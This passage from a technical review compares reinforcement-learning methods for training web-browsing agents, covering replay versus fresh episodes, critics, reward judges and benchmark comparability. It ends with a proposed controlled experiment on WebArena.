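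On WebArena, this training raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B solved in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) from 27.4% to 38.1%. With a single attempt, the gain was 8.1 points. Pass@5 scores aren't comparable with WebAgent-R1's 44.8%, because extra attempts can raise a score greatly. For example, Yang and colleagues report that OpenWebRL's 4B agent scores 64% to 74% with one attempt and more than 90% when any of four attempts counts.

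Guo and colleagues also trained this agent on the test tasks, though without the reference answers. The result shows that an agent can improve on known tasks with only a judge's feedback, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do on new ones. The map site improved most, from 8.2% to 42.3%, while no other site gained more than 10 points.

OpAgent's better-known figure, 71.6% on WebArena, comes from a system of modules that mostly run on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with hand-written tips for each website. The only module Guo and colleagues trained themselves is a supervised model that locates elements on the page, so the 71.6% is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

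OpAgent reuses old episodes without a replay buffer. Guo and colleagues collect high-scoring episodes from reinforcement learning, add them to the supervised training data, and train again. They credit this with raising the average judge score on 87 live websites from 3.09 to 3.56 out of 5. But the agent that scored 3.09 had no supervised stage, so the gain may come from the other supervised data.

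### Data age and everything else

The table extends the classification to later systems.

| System | On-policy | Age of the training data | Source of the reward | Critic | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR, as tested on WebArena-Lite | No | Fixed store from WebRL's first phase | Trained judge | Yes | WebArena |
| DigiRL | No | Buffer from the whole run | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Two | Android phones |
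| WebRL | No | New episodes and successes from all earlier phases | Trained judge | Yes | WebArena |
| WebAgent-R1 | Yes | Latest batch | Rules | No | WebArena |
| WebGym | Nearly | Apparently the last four rounds | GPT-4o | No | Live websites |
| OpenWebRL | Yes | Latest batch, used twice | GPT-4.1 or a small trained judge | No | Live websites |
| MolmoWeb 2 | Nearly | Recent versions, through an asynchronous queue | GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Live websites |
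| RSPO | Mostly | Latest batch, plus one-eighth from a recent copy of the agent | The simulator's own score | No, when used with GRPO | WebShop and ALFWorld |
| OpAgent | Yes | Latest batch, with old successes reused for cloning | WebJudge and step penalties | No | Live websites and WebArena |

No two systems in the table differ only in the age of their data. AWR, DigiRL and WebRL all combine old data with a critic, while the systems that train mainly on fresh or recent episodes generally have no critic. UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent not in the table, is an exception to this pattern. Yang and colleagues list it as trained with PPO, an on-policy method that uses a critic. If WebRL outperforms another system in the table, the reason could as easily be its critic as its buffer.

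WebGym and OpenWebRL both trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on live websites with tasks from the same collection, but their results are hard to compare directly because they used different tests. WebGym's filtered cloning raised its agent's success rate by 16.7 points. OpenWebRL started from a cloned model and raised its success rate by 12.0 points with GRPO. Bai and colleagues built WebGym's collection partly from Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, two of OpenWebRL's three benchmarks, so an agent trained on the full collection couldn't be tested fairly on them.

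Models that took both sets of tests don't help much, because the ranking depends on which one serves as the reference.

| Reference model | WebGym agent's lead on WebGym's test | OpenWebRL 8B agent's average lead on its three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.8 points | 30.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.1 points | 2.9 points |

Differences in test setup probably explain much of this reversal. In the results that Yang and colleagues compiled, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 51.4% with a limit of 30 steps and 61.9% with a limit of 100. Raising the step limit added 10.5 points, almost as much as the 12.0 points OpenWebRL's 8B agent gained from reinforcement learning.

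### The closest experiments

No published experiment on web agents seems to compare fresh episodes with replay while keeping everything else the same, including the budget. WebRL's test without its buffer comes closest on realistic websites, but the version with the buffer also trained on up to three times as much data.

Qi and colleagues ran a more controlled test that varied only the critic's data and trained the policy on new and stored episodes in both versions. The agent did better when the critic learned from stored episodes as well as new ones. The extra data helped overall, even though stored successes could in principle make a critic too optimistic. In another experiment, WebRL's loss with new and stored data beat an AWR-like loss with new data alone. Because the loss and the data both changed, that comparison can't isolate the effect of replay.

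In the RSPO study's WebShop experiment, the version that used the agent's own past episodes finished 8.1 points below GRPO on fresh episodes alone. This is the closest to a direct test on web-like tasks, but it covers only three runs of each version. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the difference is about two standard errors.

The ARPO and MobileRL experiments, on desktops and phones, instead favour adding replay to GRPO.

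### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use WebArena, with every run starting from the same cloned model and using the same tasks, prompt, turn limit and checking rules. Each run would collect about 5,000 episodes, roughly as many as WebRL. The runs would differ only in how they use those episodes:

- *Single use* trains on each fresh batch once and discards it.
- *Replay* trains on each fresh batch together with stored episodes from earlier in the run.
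- *Repetition* trains on each fresh batch several times, so that it makes as many updates as replay, and then discards it.

Without the repetition runs, replay could do better simply because it makes more updates. OpenWebRL's agent, for example, learned better with two passes over each batch than with one, without any older episodes.

The choice of loss could favour one side, because GRPO was designed for fresh episodes and WebRL's loss for stored ones. The developers would therefore need to try both losses and tune each version with equal effort. They should report results by both number of episodes and total computing time, since replay reduces browsing but adds updates. In an equal-time comparison, the runs that use each episode once could collect more episodes in the time they save on updates.

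If results vary by 4 points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference between versions with 80% probability takes about ten runs of each, while a 10-point difference takes about three. With one loss, thirty runs of 5,000 episodes would total 150,000 episodes, less than three times what OpenWebRL used to train its 4B agent. Tuning and the second loss would require more episodes, but a well-funded laboratory could afford the experiment.

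WebArena's resets probably make replay look more effective than it would be on live websites, so the developers should also repeat the experiment there over several weeks to see how much of any benefit remains as the pages change.
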